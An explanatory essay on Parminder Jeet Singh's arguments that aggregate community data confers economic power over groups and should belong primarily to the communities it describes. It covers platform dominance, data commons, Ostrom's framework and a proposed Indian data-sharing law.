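# Parminder Jeet Singh on community data, data commons and economic rights over data

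## Singh's claim that control of data brings economic power

Parminder Jeet Singh is a researcher on the digital economy and a former executive director of IT for Change, an Indian NGO that works on digital technology and social change. He argues that data about a group of people is an economic resource, that whoever controls it gains power over the group's economic life, and that the group should therefore hold the leading rights to it. The World Economic Forum's profile *Parminder Jeet Singh* records that he advised the UN's Internet Governance Forum and sat on two UN committees about internet policy. He also served on a task force of Think20, the G20's research network, and on the Indian government's expert committee on data. His main co-authors are Anita Gurumurthy, also of IT for Change, and Jai Vipra. The key texts are these:

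- 2017: *Digital Industrialisation in Developing Countries*, a long paper for the Commonwealth Secretariat and the fullest account of how he thinks platforms gain control.
- 2019: *Economic Rights Over Data*, with Vipra, in the journal *Development*, on community ownership of data.
- October 2019: *Data and Digital Intelligence Commons*, which applies Elinor Ostrom's theory of shared resources to data.
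- January 2020: *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, with Gurumurthy, a policy brief that condenses the October paper and proposes a statute.
- 2020: *Breaking Up Big Tech*, a working paper on separating the data, cloud and intelligence businesses of large companies, listed on IT for Change's author page *Parminder Jeet Singh*.
- January 2021: *Economic Governance of Data*, with Gurumurthy, a discussion draft.
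- November 2022: *A Primer on Data and Economic Justice*, with Gurumurthy, for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body.
- April 2023: *An ‘Atmanirbhar’ AI Will Benefit India. Here’s Why*, a newspaper essay ("atmanirbhar" means self-reliant).

### Four kinds of data

Singh's claim about power mainly concerns aggregate non-personal data, one of four classes of data that he and Gurumurthy distinguish in their 2020 brief. Personal data identifies an individual, who is supposed to hold most of the rights over it. Public data comes from government agencies. Governments hold the economic rights to it, and they usually face calls to share it openly with businesses and others. Private data is produced wholly or mostly within an organisation, and Singh and Gurumurthy accept that the organisation may keep it for its own exclusive use. Aggregate non-personal data is about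 many people or things and identifies no individual. It includes anonymised records of groups, readings from objects outside the collecting company, and measurements of natural phenomena. They call it community data when it comes from a group of people or from things associated with them.

In a food delivery app, a customer's name, address and order history are personal data. The city's register of licensed kitchens is public data, and the app company's payroll is private data. What a whole neighbourhood eats on a weekday evening, and at what price, is community data. Singh complains that no law settles who holds the economic rights to community data.

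IT for Change's 2019 essay *Looking Beyond Privacy* places anonymised and aggregated data at the centre of the digital economy. Targeted advertising, which made the first internet giants rich, needs personal data, but AI and the management of transport networks or supply chains need patterns across very many people. The 2022 primer adds that as a system gets better at finding patterns in aggregate data, it may need less individual data when someone applies it to a particular person. A privacy law could therefore work perfectly and still leave the most valuable data with whoever collected it.

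### From connecting a sector to controlling it

Singh built the causal argument in 2017 on a study of start-ups in Bangalore. He first separates companies that sell software from those he considers properly digital, whose business rests on "digital intelligence", his term for the insights, predictions and AI systems that companies derive from data. A firm can write software once and sell it almost anywhere, but data is local, and more valuable the more local it is. He then singles out the few digital companies that try to own an entire sector's marketplace, as Uber does with taxis. Nine of India's eleven "unicorns" (start-ups valued at over a billion dollars) in 2016 were of this type.

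Such a platform loses money at first because it subsidises buyers and sellers to attract as many of both as it can, and buys up smaller competitors. In 2017 Singh named Amazon, Uber and their Indian rivals Flipkart and Ola among the companies losing money in India on this plan. Investors accept the losses because most of the returns go to one firm. A fund director quoted by Singh estimated that the leading firm in each market had made 80 to 90 per cent of the money from ten years of technology investing. At this stage the platform only connects people. Its asset is a directory of buyers and suppliers, and its advantage is the network effect, in which each new driver makes the app more useful to riders and vice versa.

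Every transaction also leaves a record. As the records pile up, the platform company can see prices, shortages and habits across the sector that no single driver or shopkeeper can see. It starts to use this information to time production to demand, reduce inventories, plan deliveries and tailor offers to each customer. Singh regards the savings from this coordination as real and large. They draw in more business, which yields more data and further improves the platform's intelligence. He thinks this second loop secures the lead that the network effect created. In the 2022 primer, Singh and Gurumurthy describe the same change as a move from network power, the power to decide who connects with whom and on what terms, to data and AI power.

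In the last stage, control, the platform company knows far more about both sides of the market than either side knows, and it can take profit from both. Singh's example is the opaque, shifting prices that Uber introduced and Amazon later adopted. He also draws on a 2017 opinion by Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the European Court of Justice (who advises the judges before they rule). Szpunar wrote that Uber organises and operates urban transport itself, and that its prices and rules let it manage drivers at least as effectively as an employer who gives formal orders.

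The company then spreads along the supply chain. Alibaba, the Chinese retail platform, offered to run supplies and logistics for small family shops in China, leaving the owners to serve customers. Singh finds this the most telling case because he thinks it shows that Alibaba's core business was always a monopoly on the intelligence of the consumer goods sector, rather than selling. He compares such a platform to the sector's "brain", and calls the digital economy a "post-market phenomenon" because privately owned intelligence takes over the organising role of public price signals.

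In the 2017 paper, the reason for having only one brain is coordination. If two companies each see half of a city's taxi trips, neither can dispatch cars as well as one company that sees them all. Singh and Gurumurthy went further in 2020, writing that a single controller is "exponentially more intelligent" than several. They state this as a basic feature of data-based intelligence and do not derive it. They also argue that newcomers face a barrier to entry, because they need a platform to collect the data and need the data to build a platform that anyone would use. They therefore reject the incumbents' reply that anybody is free to collect the same data.

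Even a scrupulous company would end up controlling the sector, because the gain in efficiency itself concentrates power. This is the strongest form of Singh's claim, and it explains why he objects to private ownership of the sector's "brain" but hardly at all to the brain itself. He does ask, though, whether a society might do well to accept a somewhat less intelligent and less efficient system in return for spreading control more widely.

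### Restaurants, traders and drivers

One of the clearest examples in Singh and Gurumurthy's 2021 draft involves restaurants. In a study by the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust authority, restaurant owners complained that delivery companies would not share data about the restaurants' own customers. The delivery companies used that data to compete directly with the restaurants it came from, by setting up "cloud kitchens" that cook only for delivery.

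The dispute has since grown. According to The India Forum, the grocery arm of the delivery company Zomato launched Bistro in December 2024, promising meals and snacks from its own kitchens in ten minutes. Zomato's rival Swiggy, whose earlier quick-delivery service relied on nearby restaurants, followed in January 2025 with Snacc, which also works from a central location. The National Restaurants Association of India called this a "breach of trust".

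Traders on Amazon are in much the same position. When Singh and Gurumurthy wrote the draft, competition authorities in the European Union and the United States were investigating whether Amazon used data about its merchants to develop rival products. Some Uber drivers in Europe tried to obtain the data through privacy law, without much success, but a small trading company does not have even that option because privacy law protects human beings, not legal persons such as companies.

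Rival products are only part of the harm they have in mind. A platform company can pool the records of thousands of restaurants or drivers and use what it learns to bargain with each of them, even if it never competes with them. They think this happens all the time and would continue under a rule that only banned platforms from competing with their users. They also suggest that Uber could use the intelligence it gained from its drivers' work to develop driverless taxis.

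### Data enclosure and ownership by habit

A platform company that gathers data only through its own service is limited to the sectors it has entered, but offering free AI tools lets it reach data from other sectors. In the 2020 brief, Singh and Gurumurthy observed that the big digital companies were giving away AI engines that had cost a great deal to develop, and they saw access to data as the motive. When other businesses bring their data to these engines for insights, the engines' owners gain access to almost every kind of data in society. They call the result "data enclosures", a phrase that recalls landowners fencing off common land.

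Singh and Gurumurthy argue that practice can create ownership just as law can. No law made a ride-hailing company the owner of a city's traffic patterns, but the company collected the data, kept it behind its own technology and treated it as property. Once enough money and enough business models rest on the assumption that the collector owns the data, they argue, everyone will have to accept it as if it were property law, because changing it would disrupt too much. IT for Change's 2019 essay *Why owning their national data is important for developing countries* cites the old saying that possession is ninety per cent of the law.

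Existing privacy law does not change the habit either. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw their personal data or move it to another provider. But as the 2021 draft points out, the collector has no duty to share any of the value it gains by aggregating that data, either with the individuals who supplied it or with the group they belong to. Singh writes with urgency because he thinks the default can still be changed but will become fixed.

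### Digital industrialisation

Singh applies the same reasoning to countries. In *Digital Economy, Digital Industrialization* (2018), a set of slides for the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, he defined industrialisation as separating physical power from human and animal bodies and putting it into machines. In his account, digitalisation does the same with intelligence, and the platform replaces the factory as the site around which production is organised. "Digital industrialisation" is the process by which a country builds its own capacity to turn data into intelligence.

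He does not expect markets to do this unaided. The industrial policy in the 2017 paper has five parts: laws for electronic transactions, support for domestic start-ups, public data infrastructure, regulation of platforms that dominate a sector, and public or community platforms in some key areas. His main evidence that a latecomer needs protection is China, which alone had stood up to American dominance and had used protectionist policies to do so. He contrasts China with the European Union, whose digital industry was weak despite its technical skill and business strength.

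IT for Change compares the position of countries that fail to industrialise digitally to colonial trade. In its account, industrial powers took minerals from the colonies and sold them manufactured goods, and profit accumulated in the North long after the colonies had won political independence. Data is now the raw material and digital intelligence the finished product. A country that supplies data and buys digital intelligence keeps the low-end work, such as contract manufacturing, logistics and tagging pictures, while most of the value goes abroad.

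The essay calls this a repeat of industrial colonisation, "perhaps even worse", because a buyer of data, unlike a buyer of ore, learns about the people who supply it. A buyer of data about farmers learns how they farm, what their soil is like and what they are likely to do next, and can use that knowledge to dictate terms to them. This is also why Singh opposes trade rules that guarantee the "free flow of data" across borders, which the United States had promoted in the Trans-Pacific Partnership and then at the World Trade Organization. A government that has given up the power to stop data from leaving can no longer enforce anybody's economic rights over it.

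To show how concentrated economic power had become, Singh and Gurumurthy cited a figure from UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report* of 2019 in both the 2020 brief and the 2021 draft: the United States and China accounted for 90 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms. That figure is now seven years old. The closest recent equivalent comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which estimates that companies outside the two countries manage about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and expects that share to double by 2030. The split is similar, but Deloitte measures computing capacity rather than market value, and there is disagreement over whether computing power now matters more than data.

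### From platforms to AI systems

AI was part of the argument well before ChatGPT. In a 2020 essay summarised on IT for Change's author page, Singh wrote that power in the industrial age had depended on expertise in manufacturing and that in a digital society it would probably depend on command over AI. The April 2023 essay in the *Hindustan Times* takes ChatGPT as its starting point, as the moment when the public noticed what AI could do, and then turns to AI in government. (The AI Now Institute, a US research group, cites the essay under Singh's name alone; the newspaper's own link to it also names Sharad Sharma.)

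Singh's main example is India's central bank, which had invited companies to build an AI system to help it supervise the financial sector and had shortlisted seven foreign ones. Singh sees three dangers. First, the system would continuously take in sensitive financial data. Contracts usually stop a supplier from taking personal data away, but anonymised data still reveals patterns, which could give foreign firms an unfair advantage or be used as a weapon by hostile actors. Second, the models would arrive partly trained on foreign data, with foreign assumptions built in. Third, once the bank depended on the system, finding a fault in it might do little good, because the bank could hardly stop using it.

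This is the same argument Singh made about platforms, but with a public authority in the restaurant's position. The supplier of the intelligence would have power over the body meant to do the supervising, and Singh thought this dependence would be far more colonising than the industrial kind. He proposed "AI Swaraj", using the Indian independence movement's word for self-rule. He argued that the bank should build enough skill in-house to keep control, split the work among several contractors, and draw on Indian companies, some of which already supplied foreign central banks with the same kind of technology.

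Singh returned to the subject in remarks to Business Standard, apparently later in 2023, when India was discussing a sovereign AI. He asked whether a country can have one if it does not own and to some degree control its data, since data is converted into AI. He also said that computing demands had become so heavy that computing would turn into a grid like the one for electricity, and that India was relying on Amazon or Microsoft to run it. He wanted a public computing infrastructure that small businesses could use.

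## Why the data should belong to the community it describes

Singh would give the primary economic rights over data to the group that the data is about. He argues against two better-established positions. Defenders of open access would let anyone collect data and keep what they collect. Defenders of individual control would give each person rights over their own data, including the right to sell it.

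### Open access, and who keeps the results

The case for open access rests on the fact that using information does not use it up. Purtova and van Maanen (2022), in *Thinking of data as an economic good*, quote the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that it is therefore socially inefficient to exclude people from knowledge, even where exclusion is possible. The United States brought a similar view to trade talks. Basu's *India’s engagement with global trade regimes on cross-border data flows* describes the American position as drawing on the ideal of the open internet and holding that data should go wherever companies can process it most efficiently. Singh complains in *Data and Digital Intelligence Commons* that many civil society activists, perhaps most, accept this too.

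Companies also argue that they should keep the data because collecting and curating it costs them money, and that anyone else who wants the same data is free to collect it themselves.

In *Taking national data seriously*, published in The Hindu in October 2019, Singh observed that global corporations treat data as a free resource until they collect it, and as private property afterwards. He thinks these positions are inconsistent. He and Gurumurthy find the same contradiction when companies claim that their data is a trade secret and also that rivals are free to gather the same data.

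Copyright does not help the collectors much either, because it does not cover facts. In its *Feist* decision, the US Supreme Court refused to protect a compilation merely for the labour that went into it. The European Union, by contrast, gave database makers a special right in return for their investment. As Singh and Gurumurthy recount, the European Commission reviewed this right in 2005 and found no proven effect on database production, which had meanwhile grown considerably in the United States without it.

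Singh and Gurumurthy argue that companies should have to share a sector's data even if anyone can collect it, because the data is a natural monopoly, something wasteful to build twice. A second company could measure the traffic and surface condition of every road in a city, as a ride-hailing company does, but it would be paying to duplicate what already exists, much like building a second electricity network. They prefer one shared set of records, with payment for companies that make special investments, such as weather stations or satellites. This is a good argument for sharing the data, but it does not show that the community should own it, since sharing would save the same money if the state or nobody owned it.

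### Individual control

The privacy scholar Alan Westin gave the classic statement of individual ownership when he concluded that personal information "should be defined as a property right". Solove quotes this conclusion in *Privacy as Property?* and disagrees with it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes the economic case that property rights and markets usually direct goods to their most valued uses, so a system of rights over data ought to solve many current problems with it. Some governments have moved in this direction. Europe gives people a right to move their personal data, Japan has certified "information banks" through which people can earn money from their data, and in 2019 the governor of California proposed a "data dividend" for the state's residents.

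Singh and Gurumurthy's reply depends on what the buyer wants the data for. Sometimes a company wants a person's data so it can serve that person better. They compare this to telling a shop assistant what kind of washing machine you need. Both sides gain, and if the shop had to pay for the information, it would add the payment to the price of the machine. Where the company is much more powerful than the customer, the exchange may well be unfair, but they think a market in data makes this worse because people will sell more data than they would otherwise have shared.

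More often, the value lies in a pattern across many people. One more record adds almost nothing to a pool of millions, so nobody will pay much for it. Selling it also harms others. Suppose a lender wants to know how much interest a city's street vendors will tolerate, and buys the payment records of a few thousand of them. Each vendor who sells gets a little money and loses almost nothing, but the lender can now set its terms for every vendor in the city, including those who refused to sell. Economists call this a negative externality. Individual choice cannot remove it, because the people harmed are not parties to the sale.

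Individual rights do not cover anonymised data, so once a record no longer identifies anyone, nobody can withdraw or move it. Singh and Gurumurthy suspect that companies already anonymise data partly for this reason. They also think it is not enough to let people form data cooperatives, as the European Union's draft Data Governance Act of 2020 did. A cooperative could combine its members' rights over their personal data, but no member has any right over the anonymised aggregate, and a platform company could refuse to deal with the cooperative.

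Cofone, in *Beyond Data Ownership*, also concludes that individual ownership fails to give people the control it promises. However, he would combine consent requirements with a right to sue for privacy harms, without giving communities ownership of data. The failure of individual ownership therefore does not by itself lead to Singh's conclusion, and Singh also needs a positive argument for community ownership.

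### Data as intelligence over a group

Singh's positive argument starts from personal data, which people are careful with because it provides deep knowledge of them that somebody else could use to manipulate them. He argues that anonymised data about a group gives the same kind of knowledge of the group, and that an exploitative company or a hostile government could use it against the group without identifying any member. In *Taking national data seriously* he lists economic, social, political and military harms. In their 2020 brief, Singh and Gurumurthy argue on moral grounds that if personal data is an extension of the person, community data is an extension of the community, which should therefore control the intelligence about itself.

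Singh and Vipra extend the term "data subject", which in privacy law means the person a record is about, to small businesses and to groups. These groups include nations, cities, villages and neighbourhoods, as well as workers, traders and producers who contribute data to a platform.

The community's rights are "primary" rather than exclusive. Several parties may have a fair claim to use the same dataset, and Singh and Gurumurthy worry that exclusive ownership would paralyse everyone who works with it. They want to settle who decides when claims conflict. A company could keep using community data and profiting from it as long as it did not harm the community, which is roughly what lawyers call a usufruct right.

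Singh and Gurumurthy also point to the European Union's draft Digital Markets Act, which gave businesses that sell through a large platform access to the aggregated data that they and their customers generate. No single business can sensibly hold a right over an aggregate that includes its competitors' data, so Singh and Gurumurthy read the provision as a collective right that the drafters did not want to call by that name. They argue that if Amazon's traders can have such a right, the residents of a city should be able to have one too.

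The argument from intelligence is strongest where the knowledge gives somebody leverage over the group, as with the street vendors. It is weaker for data that nobody could plausibly use against anyone, such as rainfall, which Singh and Gurumurthy also count as community data. For such data, they have to rely on the benefits of sharing. Who holds the intelligence also matters. They reject letting a government seize the data under eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation, because this would imply that the data had been the company's property and would give the state unchecked access to detailed intelligence about its own people. They prefer that public bodies hold the data in trust for the community.

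### From communities to nations

Singh counts the nation as a community, and in the 2020 brief he and Gurumurthy propose that data generated within a country should belong collectively to that country, subject to private rights. If a group's claim to data comes from being described by it, a fishing village has a better claim to data about its catch than the country does. But he and Gurumurthy would give the nation "overall controlling rights".

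Singh relies heavily on a nation's claim to its data when he opposes trade rules. He and Gurumurthy took the free-flow rules that the United States proposed at the World Trade Organization in July 2016 to mean that whoever collected the data would keep it along with all its value. They thought the rules were meant to stop countries from regulating data before those countries had worked out how to do so. In an earlier essay for The Hindu, Singh had objected to the phrase "free flow of data". He wrote that there is no single thing called "data" to negotiate about, because data from banks, hospitals and shops raises quite different problems, and he thought that what actually crosses the border is intelligence.

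*Taking national data seriously* applied this to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asia-Pacific trade deal that India was then negotiating. Singh thought some data should move freely across borders, but he wanted India to keep the power to decide which.

Supporters of free-flow rules can answer that trade agreements already allow for this. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, notes that the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, lets members restrict data flows for a "legitimate public policy objective", subject to conditions. Singh replied that such exceptions almost never work for developing countries, though he gave no examples in the essay. He also thought an exception was the wrong legal form for data controls, because they would be a normal part of running a digital economy.

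India kept its freedom to decide, at least in these talks. Basu records that India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the Osaka Track, a 2019 initiative for "data free flow with trust". Biswas (2019) reports in *RCEP deal creates giant new FTA in Asia Pacific* that fifteen countries concluded RCEP in November 2019 without India, though data was only one subject of that very broad agreement.

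### Ostrom and the commons

Singh turned to the American political economist Elinor Ostrom for a theory of how a group can hold a resource in common. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that people who share a pasture will overgraze it unless somebody divides it into private plots or the government takes charge. Ostrom and her followers studied real pastures, forests and fisheries and found a third possibility, in which the users make and enforce the rules themselves.

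This is why Singh stresses the difference between an open access resource and a common pool resource. Nobody governs an open access resource, so whoever has the best equipment takes the most. A village pasture is a common pool resource. The villagers have rules about who may graze there, even though it may look open to a stranger. Singh claims that companies have treated communities' data as an open access resource when it ought to be a common pool resource.

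*Data and Digital Intelligence Commons* applies Ostrom's framework for analysing institutions to a typical digital business, "somewhat summarily" according to its abstract. In Singh and Gurumurthy's summary of the result in the 2020 brief, exclusive control of data by its collector performs poorly on all six of Ostrom's criteria: economic efficiency, fiscal equivalence (whether people benefit in proportion to what they put in), redistributional equity, accountability, conformance to local actors' values, and sustainability.

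The brief states its conclusion without showing the reasoning. Some of the reasoning is easy to supply from Singh's other writing, which argues that companies waste money by collecting the same data twice and that the residents whose lives produce the data get no share of what it earns. But the brief finds against platforms on all six counts, including efficiency, which is harder to justify because Singh accepts that platforms make a sector more efficient. Without a comparison between the platform and a working alternative, the result is more like a list of complaints than a measurement.

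### Does anyone use data up?

Ostrom's common pool resources have two properties. One person's use leaves less for others, which economists call rivalry or subtractability, and it is difficult to keep people out. Purtova and van Maanen set out the standard classification:

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common pool resource (a fishery) | Public good (national defence) |
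| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good (an apple) | Club good (a toll road) |

Singh and Gurumurthy seem to contradict themselves about whether data is rivalrous. In 2020 they called it "a rivalrous system resource" and said its value was open to over-exploitation, depletion, congestion and pollution. In 2021 they called it "a non-rival good". Their case for compulsory sharing depended on this, because they argued that a company that hands over a copy can keep using the original.

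The statements are compatible if they are about different things. Ten companies can analyse the same file of taxi trips without using it up, but only one can have exclusive access to data on every trip in the city, so that position is rival. On this reading, sharing leaves the company with full use of its data but removes its advantage over everyone else, which is what Singh wants. The 2021 argument therefore understates how much the company loses by sharing.

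However, this does not make data a common pool resource, because companies can easily keep others from using their data. Singh objects to exactly this. When he and Gurumurthy write that data is "neither adequately non-rival nor non-excludable", they are, read literally, classing it as a private good, like an apple.

They took the rivalry claim from Purtova (2013), *Illusion of Personal Data as No One's Property*. She described personal data as part of an ecosystem that also includes the people it comes from and the platforms that capture them, and argued that platform companies had made it rivalrous by learning to shut others out. But shutting others out makes data excludable, not rivalrous. Purtova later gave up the claim, and in a note for IT for Change itself, *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"* (2021), she states that data is not rival. A year later she and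 van Maanen reported that almost all economists treat data as non-rival and excludable, and agreed that it is generally a club good. Coco (2024), in *Digital Enclosures and Commons Solutions*, accepts this classification but still looks for a way to adapt Ostrom's work to data.

Misuse might deplete data in a less obvious way. Purtova and van Maanen discuss Priscilla Regan's 2002 argument that people who distrust the trade in their information will withdraw from it, leaving records incomplete and out of date. This is probably the best available account of what Singh and Gurumurthy mean by "pollution". Purtova and van Maanen answer that in such arguments privacy and trust deteriorate, but nobody has shown that the data itself is depleted.

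Purtova's 2021 note separates two meanings of "data commons": a description of data as having the properties of a fishery, and a demand that people hold data in common. Singh's moral argument is of the second kind, and it holds even if data is unlike a fishery, since a lender's knowledge of street vendors is just as dangerous if a thousand other lenders have a copy. But he can no longer assume that Ostrom's rules for pastures fit data. Purtova thinks some may carry over, because they also deal with ordinary problems of cooperation. The Bennett Institute (2020), at Cambridge, also considers them the right place to start, but says they need reinterpreting for resources that nobody uses up and for groups far larger than the ones Ostrom studied.

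Purtova and van Maanen do leave Singh a way to keep the ecological comparison. They think data can be a club good and also part of a larger common pool resource, much as a fish on a market stall is a private good taken from a shared sea. Singh would then have to identify the larger resource. It might be a city's restaurant trade, which a delivery company could damage by taking too much from the restaurants. But if the aim is to protect the restaurant trade, a cap on commissions might do more than any right over data. This is close to their general warning that data governance is often a "red herring".

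IT for Change's later work relies less on rivalry. Cherian's *Who should govern our data?* summarises a 2022 paper by Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, who divide data into the information itself, the machine-readable files and the physical infrastructure. They argue that owning the files and the servers should not give a company exclusive rights over the information. They call the result a "semi-commons", in which collectors may profit from raw data but others have conditional rights to access it.

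### Forests, water and genes

Singh bases his legal argument on resources that communities already hold. India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 lets forest communities use and help govern their forests, and Singh and Gurumurthy take it as a model for dividing rights among several parties. They also quote a clause from a national water law proposed in 2015, under which water is a common pool resource that the state must hold in trust for the people and that neither the state, communities nor individuals can own. The clause supports the trusteeship they want, but hardly the language of community ownership. Huq (2022), in *The Public Trust in Data*, draws on the same trust doctrine for governing personal data.

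Traditional knowledge is a closer match because it is intangible. A 2008 policy of the Indian state of Kerala placed it in a "knowledge commons" and expressly not in the public domain. Anyone could use it non-commercially if they gave credit and returned their improvements to the commons, while commercial users had to negotiate. Singh and Gurumurthy argue that traditional knowledge and community data both record the patterns of a group's life, the former consciously and the latter not. But communities worked for generations to keep their medicine and seeds alive, whereas only the company that records a city's traffic data conserves it. An Indian court cited the communities' work when it described biological resources as in a sense their property.

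The Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, requires those who use a country's genetic resources to obtain prior consent and share the benefits. When Singh and Gurumurthy wrote in 2021, governments were arguing over whether this requirement covered gene sequences. India and other developing countries said it did. Richer countries and the International Chamber of Commerce replied that the treaty refers to genetic "material", and a sequence is information. Singh saw this as a nearly perfect test case because the dispute was about who benefits from data describing something a community already has rights over.

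The treaty's members reached a compromise in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, and the resulting Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Large companies that profit from sequence data should pay in, at indicative rates of 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue, but the decision does not compel them to. At least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Singh can fairly cite the compromise as support for the principle that an obligation to share benefits can follow a resource after it turns into data. But the payments are pooled, and companies need not ask the community a sequence came from, so the fund does not give communities the control that Singh considers the main point.

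His constitutional argument has fared worse. Article 39(b) of India's Constitution directs the state to distribute the ownership and control of "the material resources of the community" for the common good. It guides legislation, but courts cannot enforce it directly. Singh and Gurumurthy relied on a separate opinion by Justice Krishna Iyer in a 1970s Supreme Court case, which counted everything of value or use in the material world as such a resource. That would easily include data. In November 2024, a majority of a nine-judge bench rejected Iyer's reading as too broad in *Property Owners Association v State of Maharashtra*, a case about the state's power to acquire run-down buildings in Mumbai. Private property may still qualify, but a court must now consider the nature of the resource, its effect on the community's well-being, its scarcity, and the consequences of leaving it concentrated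 in private hands.

Under the judges' criteria, concentration would weigh in favour of treating community data as a community resource. Its lack of scarcity would weigh against this, and is also why it makes a poor common pool resource. Singh could reply that the judges were deciding when *private* property counts as a community resource, and that no law ever made this data the collector's property. He and Gurumurthy also cite the neighbouring clause, Article 39(c), which directs the state to prevent harmful concentrations of wealth and does not depend on what counts as a material resource.

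## How community ownership would work, and what became of it in India

No Indian statute gave communities rights over their data, so in their January 2020 brief Singh and Gurumurthy outlined one, the "National and Community Data (Protection and Sharing) Act". It would be a framework law, setting general principles and leaving the detailed rules for each sector to later legislation or to regulators, as the European Union has done for its rivers and lakes since 2000. The proposed Act would protect communities from misuse of data about them and make that data widely available, especially to India's own digital industry.

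### A law in outline

Under the central clause, community data belongs by default to the community it comes from, and the company that collected it becomes a data custodian. Since a neighbourhood cannot sign a contract or go to court, a community trustee would act for it. For a city or village, the trustee could be the nearest unit of government. The trustee might only require a company to report what it collects, or it might ban some kinds of collection.

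An independent National Data Trust would oversee the system, with quasi-judicial authority to rule on disputes. It would also decide which data a company must share, and on which of three terms. Some data would be free. If a company had added value to data, it might have to license that data on "FRAND" terms (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory), as companies already do with patents needed to meet a technical standard. Other data would go to a regulated market. The Trust could make special rules for small businesses and offer incentives to data collectors who add value.

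A unit of the Trust would also build the systems for sharing data. The Trust would therefore set the principles, judge disputes and run the infrastructure. Singh and Gurumurthy do not explain who would appoint its members.

The law would change very little at first. Each provision would take effect only when the authorities wrote rules for a particular kind of data, and until then existing practices would count as lawful. This is prudent, but companies could go on treating the data as theirs for years, and Singh warns that such practice turns into ownership. The immediate gain would be in principle, since companies could no longer claim the data as their property when they were eventually ordered to share it.

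Britain's AI strategy of 2018 relied on a different kind of data trust, in which organisations voluntarily pool data under an independent steward. Singh and Gurumurthy point out that the British government's own panel on digital competition saw limited scope for such trusts to stimulate competition in existing markets. They think the obvious reason is that the companies with the most valuable data have the most to lose by sharing it.

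In their 2021 draft, Singh and Gurumurthy look at what companies share voluntarily. Waymo, Google's sister company, released data for training driverless cars, but only for non-commercial use. The Chinese company Baidu runs a data pool open only to companies that contribute. Uber published city travel data through Movement, a project it has since closed.

### One city's traffic data

Suppose several ride-hailing companies operate in Bangalore. Every trip record describes a passenger, a driver and some roads. Once a company removes the names, no individual has a claim to the record. The city's residents become the collective data subject, because the records together show how people travel around the city.

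Singh and Gurumurthy accept that the community's boundary is blurred, since commuters from outside Bangalore also appear in the data. They would deal with this through a "legal fiction", something the law treats as true because it is useful to do so, and let a regulator judge whether a claimed community is plausible enough.

The Indian government's expert committee worked out much of this example in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY)'s *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020). The committee suggests the Directorate of Urban Land Transport, a state agency, as a possible trustee. Elsewhere in the report, a non-profit body takes that role and works with the Directorate, the police and the platforms. The trustee would ask every major ride-hailing company for the start time, end time and location of its rides, as often as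 the purpose required.

Neither the brief nor the committee's report sorts all of a company's records by the terms of access. One plausible sorting, under the 2020 outline, is this:

| Data | What would happen to it |
|---|---|
| A passenger's name and trip history | Privacy law applies |
| Times and places of anonymised rides | The company shares it, probably free |
| A cleaned, continuously updated map of road speeds | The company licenses it on FRAND terms |
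| Forecasts of demand in each neighbourhood | The company sells it in a regulated market, or keeps it |
| Payroll and internal productivity records | The company keeps it |

The fourth row is difficult because, as Singh and Gurumurthy admit, somebody still has to work out when processed data becomes mostly the company's own. The answer matters a great deal because, in Singh's account of economic power, a platform company dominates a sector through its intelligence. A rival with the raw trip records would still have to build that intelligence.

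City planners could use the shared records to retime traffic lights, and a start-up could use them to build a competing app. Under the committee's rules, any organisation registered in India could apply to the trustee and might pay a nominal charge. Individuals could not apply, so Bangalore residents would have no direct access to data that was meant to belong to them.

Under its usufruct right, the ride-hailing company could still use the trip data to dispatch cars and could keep the profits, as long as it did not harm the residents. Singh and Gurumurthy count both loss of privacy and economic exploitation as harm. A company that used the data to find neighbourhoods with no other transport, and then raised fares there, might exceed its right. The regulator would have to decide when such pricing becomes exploitation.

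Singh and Gurumurthy also describe a version in which the drivers are the data subject. Uber's drivers in a European city would form a data cooperative, which the EU's draft Data Governance Act encouraged, and then use the access rights in the draft Digital Markets Act to obtain their combined data. Singh and Gurumurthy think the drivers could then control how Uber used the data and would practically become co-owners of the business.

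That conclusion goes too far. A right of access gives the drivers a copy of the data, which would help them bargain or move to another app, but it does not let them veto what Uber does with its own copy. The example also shows a problem with primary economic rights, which are supposed to settle who decides when claims conflict. The trip data is about both the drivers and the residents, so both groups would hold primary rights. If the drivers wanted to use the data to raise fares and the residents wanted to use it to lower them, the National Data Trust would have to choose between them.

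### Separating the layers of Big Tech

Sharing data would leave the rest of a large technology company intact. Singh (2020), in *Breaking up Big Tech*, divides such a company into four layers: collecting data, storing and processing it in the cloud, developing digital intelligence, and applying that intelligence in services for consumers. He thinks the company's power comes from owning all four, and that regulators should be able to force the company to separate them.

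Singh expects little from fines and rules of conduct, because regulators would have to monitor a company constantly, and by the time they acted it would have changed its business model. He also considers a stronger proposal, by the American legal scholar Lina Khan, to stop platform owners from competing with the businesses that trade on their platforms. India already imposes such a separation on foreign-funded e-commerce companies, but Singh and Gurumurthy saw no great effect on those companies' power. Singh thinks this is because the platform owner still has the data.

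Under the separations Singh himself proposes, an independent institution would hold the data, and apps could send records straight to it through a software interface. Cloud companies would provide storage and computing without learning anything from their customers' data, a principle he calls "cloud neutrality" by analogy with the rule that telecom networks must treat all traffic alike. A company that developed AI for hospitals could not run hospitals. Alternatively, the hospitals could own the AI jointly, with each keeping its patients' records and passing on only periodic insights from them, a technique called federated learning.

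Full separation would restrict companies more than the usufruct right would. A ride-hailing company with a usufruct right keeps its own store of data, whereas under full separation it would have to draw on an outside store that its rivals also use. Singh presents full separation as an ideal type and would let regulators separate only some layers, or separate them partially. He does not estimate how much efficiency would be lost under any of these arrangements, although his theory implies that the loss could be large, since platforms improve by feeding what they learn from each transaction straight back into the service.

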